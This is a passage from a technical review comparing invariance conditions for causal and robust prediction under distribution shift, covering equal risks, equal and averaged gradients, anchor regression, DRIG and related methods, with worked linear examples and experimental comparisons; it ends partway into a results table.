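Shen and colleagues work out when the causal predictor satisfies each condition in a linear model with additive interventions. The interventions may affect the covariates, the outcome or both, and there may be latent confounding.

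| Condition | Y undisturbed, no confounding | Y undisturbed, confounding | Y disturbed, with or without confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | yes | no | no |
| Same mean, or shared optimum | yes | no | no |
| Equal risk | yes | yes | no |
| Equal gradients | yes | yes | under two conditions |
| Averaged gradients | yes | yes | under looser conditions |

The two conditions for equal gradients are that Y affects none of the covariates and that the disturbances to Y and to the covariates have the same average product in every environment. For averaged gradients, this product only has to match the reference environment on average. Y may also affect covariates if the average squared disturbance to Y matches the reference too. Shen and colleagues conclude that averaged gradient invariance requires the weakest assumptions of those compared.

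Their argument for the gradient rows rests on one formula. At the causal predictor, the residual is just the noise in Y, so the gradient is −2 times the average product of the covariates and that noise. This average product is

C_x · (E[ε_x ε_y] + E[δ_x δ_y]) + C_xy · (E[ε_y²] + E[δ_y²]).

Here ε is the noise shared by all environments and δ is the disturbance that an environment adds. As before, C_x is the total effect of the covariates' own noise on the covariates, and C_xy is the total effect of the noise in Y on them. Confounding appears only in E[ε_x ε_y], which is the same in every environment. If no environment disturbs Y, both terms containing δ_y are zero and the gradient is constant. If an environment disturbs Y, the first of these terms must stay constant, and the second matters only if Y affects some covariate.

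The other rows follow from earlier results. Confounding makes the conditional distribution and the conditional mean differ between environments but leaves the risk unchanged, while a disturbance to Y changes all three.

#### Three qualifications

Conditional mean invariance can hold when gradient invariance fails, which the table's last column does not show. Shen and colleagues define a disturbance to Y so that both its mean and its mean square vary, and a shift in the mean changes the conditional mean. But an environment may change only the variance. In the earlier variant, the noise in Y has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. The conditional mean given X1 is the same in both hospitals, but no linear predictor has equal gradients. Averaging does not help with two environments, so the condition that supposedly assumes the least fails even though conditional mean invariance holds.

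A pure shift in the mean may also be less of a problem than the table suggests. If one hospital scores every patient two points higher, an analyst can subtract each hospital's averages from its data. This removes the shift and restores every condition that held without it. The resulting predictor ranks patients within a new hospital but does not give the overall severity there.

When Y affects some covariate, the averaged condition is also less flexible than it looks. The reference is the environment with the lowest risk. At the causal predictor, this is the environment where the noise in Y has the smallest mean square. An average can equal the smallest value only if all the values are equal, so the noise in Y must have the same mean square in every environment. Unless other changes cancel exactly, only the correlation between the disturbances to Y and those to the covariates may vary.

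The proof also contains a slip. Its first case, without confounding or disturbances to Y, gives the gradient at the causal predictor as zero. This is wrong if a covariate is an effect of Y, because that covariate contains the noise in Y. In the running system, the gradient is (0, −2). The conclusion still holds because this vector is the same in every environment, but a method that pushes the whole gradient towards zero would reject the causal predictor.

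### A confounded system, first shifted and then controlled

The comparison covers only additive interventions, and an example from Shen and colleagues shows how much it depends on that restriction. In the example, Y = 2X + noise, where X is the only covariate. In the first environment, X and the noise both have variance 1, and a latent confounder gives them a covariance of 0.5. The second environment adds an independent Gaussian term with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to X, which raises the mean square of X from 1 to 2.25. The predictors have the form bX, with no intercept.

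The second environment now has a do-intervention instead of the shift. The intervention sets X independently of the noise in Y and gives it the same mean square of 2.25. The table shows which values of b each approach produces.

| Approach | Second environment shifts X | Second environment sets X |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares in the first environment | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Least squares in the second environment | 2.22 | 2 |
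| Equal risk | 2 | 2 or 1.2 |
| Equal gradients | 2 | 1.6 |

To derive these numbers, write d = 2 − b for the error in the coefficient, m for the mean square of X, and c for the average product of X and the noise in Y. The residual is dX + noise, so the risk is

md² + 2cd + 1,

and the gradient is −2(md + c). The least-squares coefficient makes the gradient zero, which gives b = 2 + c/m.

With the shift, c is 0.5 in both environments. Equal risk requires 1.25d² = 0 and equal gradients require 1.25d = 0, so both conditions give b = 2. Invariant causal prediction selects no predictors here, because both the regression on X and the marginal distribution of Y change between environments.

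With the do-intervention, c is 0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Equal gradients now require d + 0.5 = 2.25d, so d = 0.4 and b = 1.6. Equal risks require d² + d = 2.25d², so d = 0 or d = 0.8. The causal coefficient (d = 0) has a risk of 1 in both environments and b = 1.2 (d = 0.8) has a risk of 2.44 in both, so choosing the solution with the lower risk recovers the causal coefficient.

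This choice works whenever X is the only covariate and an intervention sets it independently of the noise in one environment. The causal coefficient then minimises the risk in that environment, so any other predictor whose risk is equal across environments must have a higher risk. The argument fails if the covariates include an effect of Y, because that effect carries information about the noise even when an intervention sets X.

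A do-intervention violates the assumption that Rothenhäusler and colleagues call constant confounding. They also derive their method without structural equations, from assumptions about what the outcome would be at different values of the covariates. In that version, constant confounding means that the covariance between the covariates and the outcome that would occur if all covariates were zero is the same in every environment. A do-intervention reduces this covariance to zero in only one environment.

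The resulting error in the equal-gradient coefficient is the change in c divided by the change in m. It is small when the intervention is large. If the second environment sets X with a mean square of 10, the coefficient is 1.94. With a mean square of 0.5 it is 3, and with a mean square of 1 no coefficient has equal gradients. These results are little help in detecting a violation of the assumption, because with two environments and one covariate there is usually exactly one solution, whether or not the assumption holds.

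A third environment can reveal the problem. If it also sets X from outside, but with a different mean square, no coefficient has equal gradients in all three environments, and only the coefficient 2 has equal risks. Matching gradients between just the two environments that set X from outside would also give 2.

DRIG happens to do better here than averaged gradient invariance, the condition it is based on. Neither environment is a proper reference after the do-intervention, so DRIG penalises unequal risks instead. With equal weights, it returns 2 whenever γ ≥ 2.

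An analyst who knows that the second environment is a randomised experiment needs none of these methods, since least squares there gives 2. Invariance methods are useful when the analyst doesn't know how the environments came to differ, but without that knowledge it is also hard to tell whether constant confounding is plausible.

### Where the causal predictor satisfies each condition

The next table lists the settings from this and earlier sections. Each has two environments and no latent confounding unless noted in its row. In these linear examples, a shared optimal predictor on the direct causes exists exactly when the conditional means agree, so one column covers both conditions.

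| What differs between environments | Same distribution | Same mean | Equal risk | Equal gradients | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances to the covariates | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with fixed confounding | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Somebody sets a confounded cause in one environment | no | no | yes | no | no |
| An effect of Y gets a new equation | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
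| The noise variance of Y, which has an effect among the covariates | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The noise variance of Y, which has no such effect | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The spread of a cause that also determines how noisy Y is; Y has an effect | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The correlation between disturbances to Y and to its cause, with opposite signs in two of three environments; Y has no effect | no | no | no | no | yes |
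| The variance of a latent confounder | no | no | no | no | no |

No condition is the weakest in every setting. Only equal risk holds when an intervention sets a confounded cause, only equal conditional means hold when Y has an effect and its noise variance changes, and only the averaged-gradient condition holds under opposite correlations. Equal distributions and equal gradients cannot be the weakest either, because equal distributions imply equal means and equal gradients imply the averaged-gradient condition.

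Some rows are more likely in practice than others. Opposite correlations that cancel exactly seem rare, so averaging probably has only a small advantage in validity over full gradient invariance. Changes to the equations for effects of Y seem common, since hospitals replace test machines and change their coding rules. Changes in the noise of the outcome also seem common, for instance when one hospital records severity less carefully. If these recording errors do not influence the test result, the row without an effect applies, because the test still reflects the true severity.

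The failure in the last row is a serious limitation because some hospitals serve more varied populations than others, so the variance of unrecorded traits will often differ between them. Strong disturbances to the covariates can reduce the resulting bias but do not remove it.

#### When the outcome causes the features

The table assumes that the predictor should rely on the causes of Y, but in many image problems the useful features are effects of Y. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a system that screens photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, partly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. The system should look for damaged blood vessels in the picture, even though they are an effect of the disease.

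Wang and Veitch assume that an unobserved common cause links the outcome to irrelevant factors such as lighting, and that only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. They prove that three families of causal structure fit this description. What stays the same about the good features, meaning those that the irrelevant factors do not influence, depends on the structure:

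- **The outcome causes the features.** The features have the same distribution given the outcome. The retina photographs are an example.
- **The good features are the causes of the outcome.** The outcome has the same distribution given the features. An example is predicting disease from many medical tests whose links to patients' demographics differ between hospitals.
- **The common cause affects the outcome, which does not cause the features.** The features themselves have the same distribution everywhere. The example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, where cheerful people both write and judge reviews more favourably.

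Only the second structure matches conditional distribution invariance as this literature usually defines it. Suppose that, under the first structure, damaged vessels are visible in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in every clinic. If 10% of patients are ill in one clinic and 30% in another, the probability of illness given visible damage is 47% in the first clinic and 77% in the second. This probability is the conditional mean, and because it differs between clinics, IRM would reject the feature even though its distribution given illness status is the same in both.

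A predictor based on this feature can still have equal risk in both clinics. If it outputs 0.91 when damage is visible and 0.22 otherwise, its mean squared error is about 0.13 for ill and healthy patients alike, so the share of ill patients hardly affects its risk. However, its predictions are badly calibrated, because the outputs are not the true probabilities in either clinic. A good feature can therefore allow equal risk even when it does not allow equal conditional means.

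Wang and Veitch point out that the different notions of invariance often contradict each other, and that no method consistently beats ERM on benchmarks with real shifts. Their results suggest that the methods may fall short partly because each suits some causal structures, and a benchmark may contain several.

### Counting equations

Whether a condition determines a unique predictor depends on how many predictors it excludes. A linear predictor with p covariates has p unknown coefficients, and each additional environment adds equations that these coefficients must satisfy.

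| Condition | Equations per added environment | Environments that can be enough | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, for a subset of s covariates | s + 1 with centred Gaussian data | 2 | search over up to 2^p subsets |
| Same mean, for a subset of s covariates | s | 2 | search over up to 2^p subsets |
| Shared optimum on linear features, as in IRMv1 | 1 quadratic | usually about p | gradient descent, possibly with several solutions |
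| Equal risk | 1 quadratic | 2, if one has larger disturbances in every direction | gradient descent, with a guarantee under that condition |
| Equal gradients | p linear | 2 | one linear system |
| Averaged gradients | p linear in total | 2 | convex minimisation, if there is a proper reference |

For invariance of the conditional distribution or the conditional mean, the data from one environment determine the coefficients for a given subset. Every equation from another environment then tests that subset, with no free coefficients left to fit. A wrong subset can pass only by coincidence or because the environments do not change the relevant mechanisms, so two environments can be enough for any number of covariates. A test of the distribution also checks the error variance, which a test of the mean does not, and for non-Gaussian data it can also compare the shape of the errors.

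IRMv1 considers every linear combination of the covariates, so all p coefficients are unknown. Each environment, including the first, gives one quadratic equation in these coefficients. With fewer than p environments, curves or surfaces of solutions usually remain. Wang and colleagues therefore say that IRM needs at least p environments. This figure is rough, because the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues can require fewer when the representation keeps several features.

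#### Why one equation can be enough for equal risk

Equal risk can determine all p coefficients from two environments if one has larger disturbances than the other in every direction, as with hospitals A and D. It supplies one equation for each environment after the first, so if the equations were linear, p + 1 environments would be needed. But they are quadratic, and in this case the squared terms cannot cancel, so one equation is enough.

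If neither environment dominates, the terms can cancel. With ten covariates and two environments, the equal-risk predictors then form a nine-dimensional surface. Minimising risk over this surface gives one predictor, or a few, but the result need not be the causal predictor, as in the example of hospitals A and B.

This requirement is demanding for two environments. Suppose ten uncorrelated disturbances have variances drawn independently from the same continuous distribution in each environment. The chance that one environment has the larger variance for all ten is 2 × (1/2)^10, or one in 512. Gradient matching only requires each disturbance's variance to differ between the environments, which is certain in this model, though its estimates would be erratic if any of the differences were small.

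The choice of environments matters as well as their number. In an example from Wang and colleagues with three covariates, each of three environments adds noise of variance 1 to a different covariate. Suppose for simplicity that the covariates do not affect each other and Y affects none of them. The risks are then equal whenever the errors in the three coefficients have the same absolute size, so four lines of predictors satisfy the equal-risk condition. Adding a fourth environment without this noise leaves only the causal predictor. Gradient matching does not need the fourth environment, because the gradient shows which coefficients are wrong.

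#### Shifts in means and in variances

The p equations from an added environment are useful only if they are independent. If the environment only shifts the covariates' means, the p equations reduce to one. Compared with an environment where all means are zero, a shift by the vector μ changes the covariates' second moments by μμᵀ, so equal gradients require only that the error in the coefficients be perpendicular to μ. Each shifted environment therefore removes one dimension from the space of possible errors.

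For this reason, as Shen and colleagues note, instrumental variable regression needs at least p environments, whereas a change in variance can disturb all directions at once. In the confounded system with an additive shift, the change in the mean is enough because there is only one covariate. The mean of Y rises by 1 and the mean of X by 0.5, so their ratio is 2, which is the causal coefficient.

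#### What happens when the environments are too similar

Gu and colleagues point out that invariant causal prediction and EILLS err in opposite directions when the environments differ too little. Even with unlimited data, invariant causal prediction may miss direct causes of Y, while EILLS finds them all but may add effects of Y and the other causes of those effects. An analyst who wants to avoid false causes would therefore prefer invariant causal prediction, and one who wants accurate predictions under familiar shifts would prefer EILLS.

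Patel measured the first kind of failure in simulations with 1,000 covariates and four direct causes. When the environments changed the distribution of Y given every set that omits a cause, the intersection of the sets that passed had an average overlap of 0.41 with the true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.15 when this requirement held only weakly. When it failed, the overlap was 0.03, and the output was nearly empty rather than wrong.

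Larger disturbances do not always help. Patel describes systems in which a strong shift in one cause pushes the outcome to its limit. Shifts in the other causes then hardly affect the outcome, so sets that omit those causes may pass the test. This cannot happen in linear systems, which is one reason results about how many environments are enough may be too optimistic for nonlinear ones.

### The price of avoiding the search

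Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the covariates, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues say limits it to fewer than 20 covariates in practice. The causal Dantzig instead solves a linear system, which for 1,000 covariates takes a few hundred million multiplications, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

Even after preselection, the computing time for the search depends heavily on how many covariates remain. An analyst who keeps ten covariates and considers sets of up to four has 385 nonempty sets to test. With 20 covariates, there are 6,195. Patel shows that the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, so a larger pool of covariates requires little extra data but much more computing time.

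A search also has to make many correct decisions at once. Patel simulated eight systems with eight covariates each and tested every set of up to three. With 500 observations, the test was right for at least 92% of each kind of set on average. But all the decisions needed to identify the direct causes were correct in only three of the eight systems, compared with seven when there were 2,000 observations. More data help only if the wrong sets clearly violate invariance. Patel therefore has to assume that they violate it by some minimum amount, which no analyst can check in advance.

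Equal gradients avoid the search because they include an equation for every covariate, whether or not the predictor uses it. These equations force the coefficients of irrelevant covariates and of effects to zero without requiring a guess about which ones they are. The same equations cause most of the failures in the table of settings. When the structural equation for an effect of Y changes, or the noise in Y changes in size, the derivative for the effect differs between environments while the derivative for the cause stays the same.

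An analyst who knows which covariates are effects of Y can leave them out. Matching the remaining derivatives then gives the causal parameter in all of those settings, even if there is also constant confounding. With patient data, the analyst may know this from the order of events, since a test performed after the illness began cannot have caused it.

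## What each condition buys when future shifts are limited

The comparisons so far treat the causal predictor as the target. Bühlmann's worst-case result supports this choice if future environments can disturb the covariates without limit. For additive disturbances, the result also holds with latent confounding, as long as the confounding does not change.

Real shifts usually have limits. Suppose no future hospital in the running example has a test with a noise variance w above some value W. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error gives X2 a weight of 1/(1 + W) and X1 the rest, and its worst-case error is W/(1 + W). For W = 4 this is 0.8, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. For W = 20 it is 0.95, so the causal predictor's worst-case error is only slightly higher when the possible shifts are large.

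### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method that stops short of exact invariance. An anchor is an observed variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the hospital label. The method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder. With a hospital label, the explained part is the hospital's average error. The method then minimises

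mean square of the remainder + γ · mean square of the explained part.

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0 it is least squares after subtracting each hospital's averages, and as γ grows without limit it approaches instrumental variable regression. It is easy to compute by multiplying each hospital's averages by √γ, leaving the deviations from them unchanged, and running least squares.

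In a linear system, this objective equals the largest mean squared error over a set of future shifts. The set contains every s for which γK − ssᵀ is positive semidefinite, where s lists the amounts that an environment adds to the variables' equations and K is the average of ssᵀ over the training environments. Roughly, these are shifts in the directions seen in training, up to √γ times as large. The equality holds because a shift s moves the average error by some linear combination of its entries. For shifts in the set, the square of that combination is at most γ times its average square in training, and some shift in the set reaches this maximum.

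Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the result with a confounded system:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise.

The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is an unobserved trait, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, least squares gives 1.67, and anchor regression gives 1 + 2/(2 + γ). If a new environment shifts X by 1.8, the mean squared error is 5 for the causal predictor, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression with γ = 5. Setting γ = 5 minimises the worst-case error over shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24), and gives a lower error than the causal predictor for shifts of up to 3.46.

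Unlike an instrumental variable, an anchor may act directly on the outcome or on a latent variable. When it does, the causal predictor can be a bad choice even against very strong shifts. If A enters the equation for H instead of the equation for X, and a future environment shifts H by t, the causal predictor's error is 5 + 4t², while anchor regression with γ = 5 has an error of about 4.02 + 0.08t². As γ grows, the anchor regression coefficient approaches 3. A rise of 1 in H raises X by 1 and Y by 3, so the predictor 3X is stable, changing by the same amount as Y when H shifts, even though it is not causal.

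### DRIG and the use of variance

Anchor regression amplifies only differences in means. In the running example, every variable has mean zero in every hospital, so anchor regression gives pooled least squares for any γ. DRIG, the method of Shen and colleagues that penalises the gap between the average risk and the reference risk, also uses differences in variance.

Let S⁰ be the second-moment matrix of the noise in the reference environment, and let D be the weighted average of the amounts by which the environments' matrices exceed it. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG has the lowest worst-case error over all future noise whose second-moment matrix is no larger than

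S⁰ + γD

in any direction. With hospitals A, B and C weighted equally and C as the reference, D adds 1 to the variances of the noise in X1 and X2 and nothing to that in Y. DRIG is therefore optimal against hospitals where v and w are at most 1 + γ. With γ = 3 it gives (0.8, 0.2), the best choice found above for W = 4.

If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression are the same method. In other cases, the difference between them matters when there are many covariates, because a mean shift has only one direction. With two environments, anchor regression can therefore extend its protection in at most two directions, whereas an environment that adds independent noise to every variable extends DRIG's protection in all directions.

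Neither method requires the environments to identify the causal parameter. If no training environment disturbs a covariate, the guarantee still holds, but for a smaller set of future shifts that excludes stronger disturbances to that covariate.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest training risk, has no tuning parameter. If one environment has larger noise than all the others in every direction, the method is optimal against noise up to that environment's level, but the analyst cannot increase the protection beyond that. With hospitals A, B and C it gives (0.8, 0.2), as does DRIG with γ = 3. Other robust methods protect against every distribution within some distance of the training data. They ignore the directions in which environments differ, so covering one distant hospital means also covering many implausible ones.

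### When an intermediate setting wins

Shen and colleagues compare the methods in the confounded system from the previous section, where Y = 2X + noise and the second environment adds a disturbance with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to X. The table shows each method's mean squared error in a new environment as the disturbance's mean square varies. That mean square is 1.25 in the second training environment. Anchor regression and DRIG both use γ = 5.

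| Predictor | Coefficient | No disturbance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first environment | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.75 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 2.68 |
| Anchor regression | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| Group optimisation | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| DRIG | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Causal | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

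DRIG beats both pooled least squares and the causal predictor when the mean square of the future disturbances is between about 1.3 and 7.2. So it helps when future disturbances are somewhat larger than those in training, by a factor of up to nearly six in this case. Pooled least squares is better below that range, and the causal predictor is better above it.

The best γ is 1.6 times the mean square of the future disturbance. An analyst usually has to guess that mean square, but data from the new environment can help even without outcomes. Shen and colleagues mention predicting heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care, where a new hospital has covariates for many patients before it has many outcomes. In the example above, the mean square of X in the new environment is 1 plus the mean square of the disturbance, so the analyst can set γ by subtracting 1 from the mean square of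 X and multiplying by 1.6.

#### When the outcome is disturbed too

In a second example, the second environment also disturbs Y. The mean squares of the disturbances are 1.25 for X and 0.06 for Y, and their average product is 0.15. Future disturbances follow the same pattern, with each of these numbers multiplied by α/2. The errors are then

- 1 + 0.030α for the causal predictor
- 0.77 + 0.055α for pooled least squares
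- 0.83 + 0.026α for DRIG with γ = 5.

DRIG now beats the causal predictor at every strength, and it beats pooled least squares once α exceeds about 2.1. Since X and Y tend to move together in the disturbances, a coefficient slightly above the causal value of 2 predicts Y better. DRIG's coefficient stays above that value even as γ grows without limit, when it approaches 2.12. This bias makes DRIG worse at finding causes, but here it improves its predictions.

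This advantage depends on the pattern of the disturbances as well as their size. If the average product of future disturbances to X and Y has the opposite sign, DRIG's error becomes 0.83 + 0.090α, and the causal predictor is better once α exceeds about 2.8. DRIG's guarantee does not always cover such disturbances.

### Shifts in directions that training never showed

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how robust any method can be when future shifts go in directions absent from the training data. They use a linear model with additive shifts to the covariates and fixed confounding. The training environments identify the causal coefficients only along the directions in which the covariates shift, so many systems are compatible with the data, and each implies a different worst-case error for the same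 predictor. They call the largest of these errors the worst-case robust risk and look for the predictor that minimises it.

Take two uncorrelated covariates, where the training environments shift only the first. In the reference environment the second has variance 1, and regressing Y on it gives a slope of 1. This slope could be a causal effect, or confounding could produce any part of it. We have to assume some bound on the unknown causal coefficient, since the error could otherwise be infinite. Let the bound be 2 in either direction, and let g be the mean square of a future shift in the second covariate. For a coefficient b between 0 and 1, the part of the worst-case robust risk that depends on the second covariate is

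g(2 + b)² + (1 − b)².

The first term comes from a system whose causal coefficient is −2. When the covariate rises, the outcome falls and the prediction rises by b times the covariate's increase, so both changes add to the error. The second term is the extra error from departing from least squares in the reference environment. The best b is (1 − 2g)/(1 + g) for g below 0.5, and zero for larger g. When shifts in the new direction may be large, the best predictor therefore ignores the covariate, which Kostin and colleagues call abstaining in that direction.

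Least squares and anchor regression both keep b = 1 here, because the anchor carries no information about the second covariate. At g = 1 the expression equals 9 for both methods and 5 for the predictor that abstains. More generally, the worst-case robust risk of all these methods grows linearly with the mean square of the new shifts, and it grows faster for least squares and anchor regression. The risk grows even for the best predictor, because g(2 + b)² is at least 4g. No choice of γ can compensate for a shift direction that is missing from the training data.

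This protection is pessimistic. If the slope of 1 is entirely causal, abstaining at g = 1 raises the actual mean squared error by 2 compared with least squares. The data cannot determine the bound on the coefficients, and a larger bound makes the predictor abstain sooner.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the approach on gene activity, using 28 target genes with three covariates each. They trained on undisturbed cells and on cells with one covariate gene knocked out, then varied the share of test cells with a different covariate gene knocked out. When that share was zero, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As it rose, existing methods did increasingly worse relative to the predictor that allows for shifts in unseen directions.

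### Losses other than squared error

The causal predictor can also be worst-case optimal under losses other than squared error. *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proves this for losses that depend only on the difference between outcome and prediction, provided that the outcome is a function of the covariates plus noise. For example, if the 90th percentile of the noise is zero, the causal function has the smallest worst-case quantile loss for predicting the outcome's 90th percentile.

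The result fails for forecasts of the whole distribution when the covariates also affect how noisy the outcome is. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss for such forecasts whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is the true distribution. Henzi and colleagues take as their forecast the distribution Y would have if somebody set the covariates to their observed values. They show that if interventions can give Y any mean and any spread, no strictly proper scoring rule gives this forecast the same risk under all those interventions.

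To see why this holds for normal distributions, suppose some rule gave every correct normal forecast the same expected score c. Draw m from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draw Y from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. For any given m, a normal forecast with mean 0 and variance 2 is wrong, so its expected score is worse than c. But averaged over m, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the same forecast is correct and its expected score should be exactly c, which is a contradiction.

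Risk can still be constant under restricted shifts, and the choice of score determines which shifts leave it constant. The logarithmic score is minus the log of the density that the forecast gives to the observed outcome. If the standard deviation of Y given X is σ(X), the correct forecast's risk under this score depends only on the average of log σ(X). Let σ(X1) = exp(X1/2), where X1 is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. As in the earlier Poisson example, the causal predictor's mean squared error grows with v, but the logarithmic score of the correct forecast is 1.42 for every v. That score changes if the mean of X1 moves.

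Henzi and colleagues turn this into a method that has the same form as V-REx but replaces squared error with a score for distributions. They choose the smallest penalty strength at which a statistical test no longer rejects equal risks. The penalty therefore depends partly on the data, though with small samples the test can easily miss unequal risks.

On single-cell data, they predicted one gene from nine others and tested on the 50 environments that differed most from the training data. Their method had the lowest errors, including the worst-case error, and predicted the mean better than V-REx with the same network architecture. Modelling the distribution may help even when only the mean matters, although this evidence comes from one outcome in one data set. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* identifies only one other earlier study of robust probabilistic prediction in the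 causal literature, which extends anchor regression.

### Limited shifts when the label causes the input

All the guarantees above that favour the causal predictor assume that causes predict the outcome. In Wang and Veitch's retina task, the useful features are instead effects of the disease. The causal structure of a task determines which invariance fits it, and Wang and Veitch argue that it also determines whether learning the right features guarantees robustness.

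Many methods require features to have the same overall distribution in every environment. In the earlier example of two clinics with different shares of ill patients, damage is visible in 17% of the first clinic's pictures and 31% of the second's, so these methods would discard the feature the system needs. A method that matches the features within each class would keep it. Another option is data augmentation, which here means altering the lighting in each picture and requiring the features to stay the same. This works only if the alteration leaves the relevant features alone, so it can change the brightness but not the number of damaged vessels.

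In this task too, exact invariance leads to a higher worst-case error than necessary when shifts are limited. The equal-risk predictor from the previous section has a mean squared error of about 0.13 in every clinic. No predictor based on this feature has a lower worst-case error if the share of ill patients can take any value. If the share always stays between 10% and 30%, as in the two clinics, it is better to output the probabilities that are correct when 30% of patients are ill, which are 0.77 if damage is visible and 0.09 otherwise. The error is then at most 0.11, but it would rise to 0.19 in a clinic where 90% of patients are ill.

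A clinic that knows its own share of ill patients can do better still. Because the distribution of damage given the disease is stable, the clinic can recompute the probabilities for its own patients. If 10% of them are ill, its error is 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the predictor designed for a share of 30%.

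## Experiments that set the conditions side by side

Identification theorems assume unlimited data and a perfectly optimised objective, whereas experiments use finite samples and require researchers to choose a penalty strength and a rule for selecting the final model. Comparing methods based on different invariance conditions under one protocol therefore tests these choices along with the conditions, and the choices often matter more.

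### Simulated systems with a known answer

In a simulation, we can measure how far each estimate lies from the causal parameter. Wang and colleagues, who developed NegDRO, simulated a linear system in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and Y = X1 + X3 + noise. X4 and X5 are effects of Y, and any further covariates are pure noise. Each of the four environments has 5,000 observations. One is undisturbed, one adds independent noise of variance 9 to each of X1 to X5, one shifts their means, and one adds a little noise.

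The noise in Y never changes and there is no latent confounding, so the causal predictor satisfies all the conditions. Any differences between the methods therefore come from whether the causal predictor is the only one that satisfies a condition, from estimation or from computing time. The table summarises the averages over 200 simulations with 5 to 120 covariates.

| Method | What it holds equal | Distance from the causal parameter | 30-minute limit |
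|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | distributions | large | reached at 20 covariates |
| EILLS | means | smallest, up to 20 covariates | reached at 25 covariates |
| NegDRO | risks | small at every size | not reached |
| Causal Dantzig | gradients | small only with 5 covariates | not reached |
| DRIG | averaged gradients | small only with 5 covariates | not reached |

Wang and colleagues set the penalty strength to 20 for both NegDRO and EILLS. For the other invariance methods, they tried many settings and kept whichever came closest to the true parameter, which no analyst could do with real data. This tuning favours those methods, but the design suits NegDRO because the disturbances to the first five covariates are larger in every direction in the environment with noise of variance 9 than in the average environment.

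The two gradient methods fail when there are covariates that no environment disturbs. Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to violated assumptions, but the two cases seem different. For the causal Dantzig, the equations have no unique solution. Suppose two hospitals differ in other ways, but an irrelevant covariate and the noise in Y each have variance 1 in both. The covariate's estimated coefficient is then roughly one sampling error divided by another. As the sample grows, both errors shrink at the same rate, so half of all estimates are wrong by more than about 0.7 however much data there is.

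DRIG would find the causal parameter in this design with unlimited data and a large γ. The undisturbed environment is a proper reference, and irrelevant covariates get zero weight when DRIG minimises the reference risk. Its failure therefore probably comes from sampling error, which a large γ magnifies. With two equally weighted hospitals of 10,000 patients each, the standard error of the irrelevant coefficient is about 0.01 at γ = 2 but about 0.4 at γ = 60. In the earlier simulation with four covariates, DRIG also moved away from the causal parameter as γ rose to 60.

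NegDRO has a similar limit. In a version where the environments disturbed all the covariates and each had 20,000 observations, its error was roughly 0.09/(1 + 4γ) + 0.05. Raising γ shrinks only the first term, so the error stays above roughly 0.05.

### Gene activity and heart rates

Shen and colleagues compared DRIG with anchor regression, group distributionally robust optimisation and least squares on two real data sets. The first contains gene activity in single human cells. The task was to predict the activity of one of ten highly active genes from that of the other nine. The training data were 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells. Each of these environments had one of the ten genes disturbed, while each test environment had a gene outside the ten disturbed.

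Shen and colleagues chose the 50 environments, from hundreds of such environments, where least squares fitted to undisturbed cells did worst. DRIG's largest error across these 50 fell as γ rose and changed little once γ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with larger errors, and group optimisation did worse than both. DRIG had more information to use because the training environments differ in variance as well as in means.

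DRIG with γ = 0 is the same least-squares fit that Shen and colleagues used to select the test environments, so some improvement from raising γ was already likely. The selection does not directly favour DRIG over anchor regression, so that comparison is more informative, though it is still only a comparison of predictions. One training environment disturbs the outcome gene, and the test environments disturb unmeasured genes, so the causal predictor may not satisfy any of the conditions here.

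The second task was to predict the average heart rate of intensive-care patients between 48 and 72 hours after admission, using 31 covariates. The training data came from 784 patients in four regions of the United States, and the test data came from 67 patients at one Boston hospital. DRIG had clearly lower error than anchor regression and group optimisation, neither of which improved on pooled least squares.

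With 67 patients from one hospital, the result could easily reflect peculiarities of that hospital. There was also no proper reference environment. Without one, DRIG penalises unequal risks, so its success may be as much evidence for matching risks as for matching gradients.

### Coloured digits and birds

Bai and colleagues ran one of the more controlled comparisons for neural networks. They used CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, to extract 512 features per picture. Every method trained only a linear classifier on these fixed features. The main purpose was to test the benefit of paired inputs, but the scores without pairs allow a direct comparison of the conditions.

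The coloured digits keep the original probabilities. The label is wrong 25% of the time, and the colour disagrees with it in 10% and 20% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The other dataset, Waterbirds, shows land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and is scored by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

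| Method | Digits | Waterbirds | Digits, with pairs | Waterbirds, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
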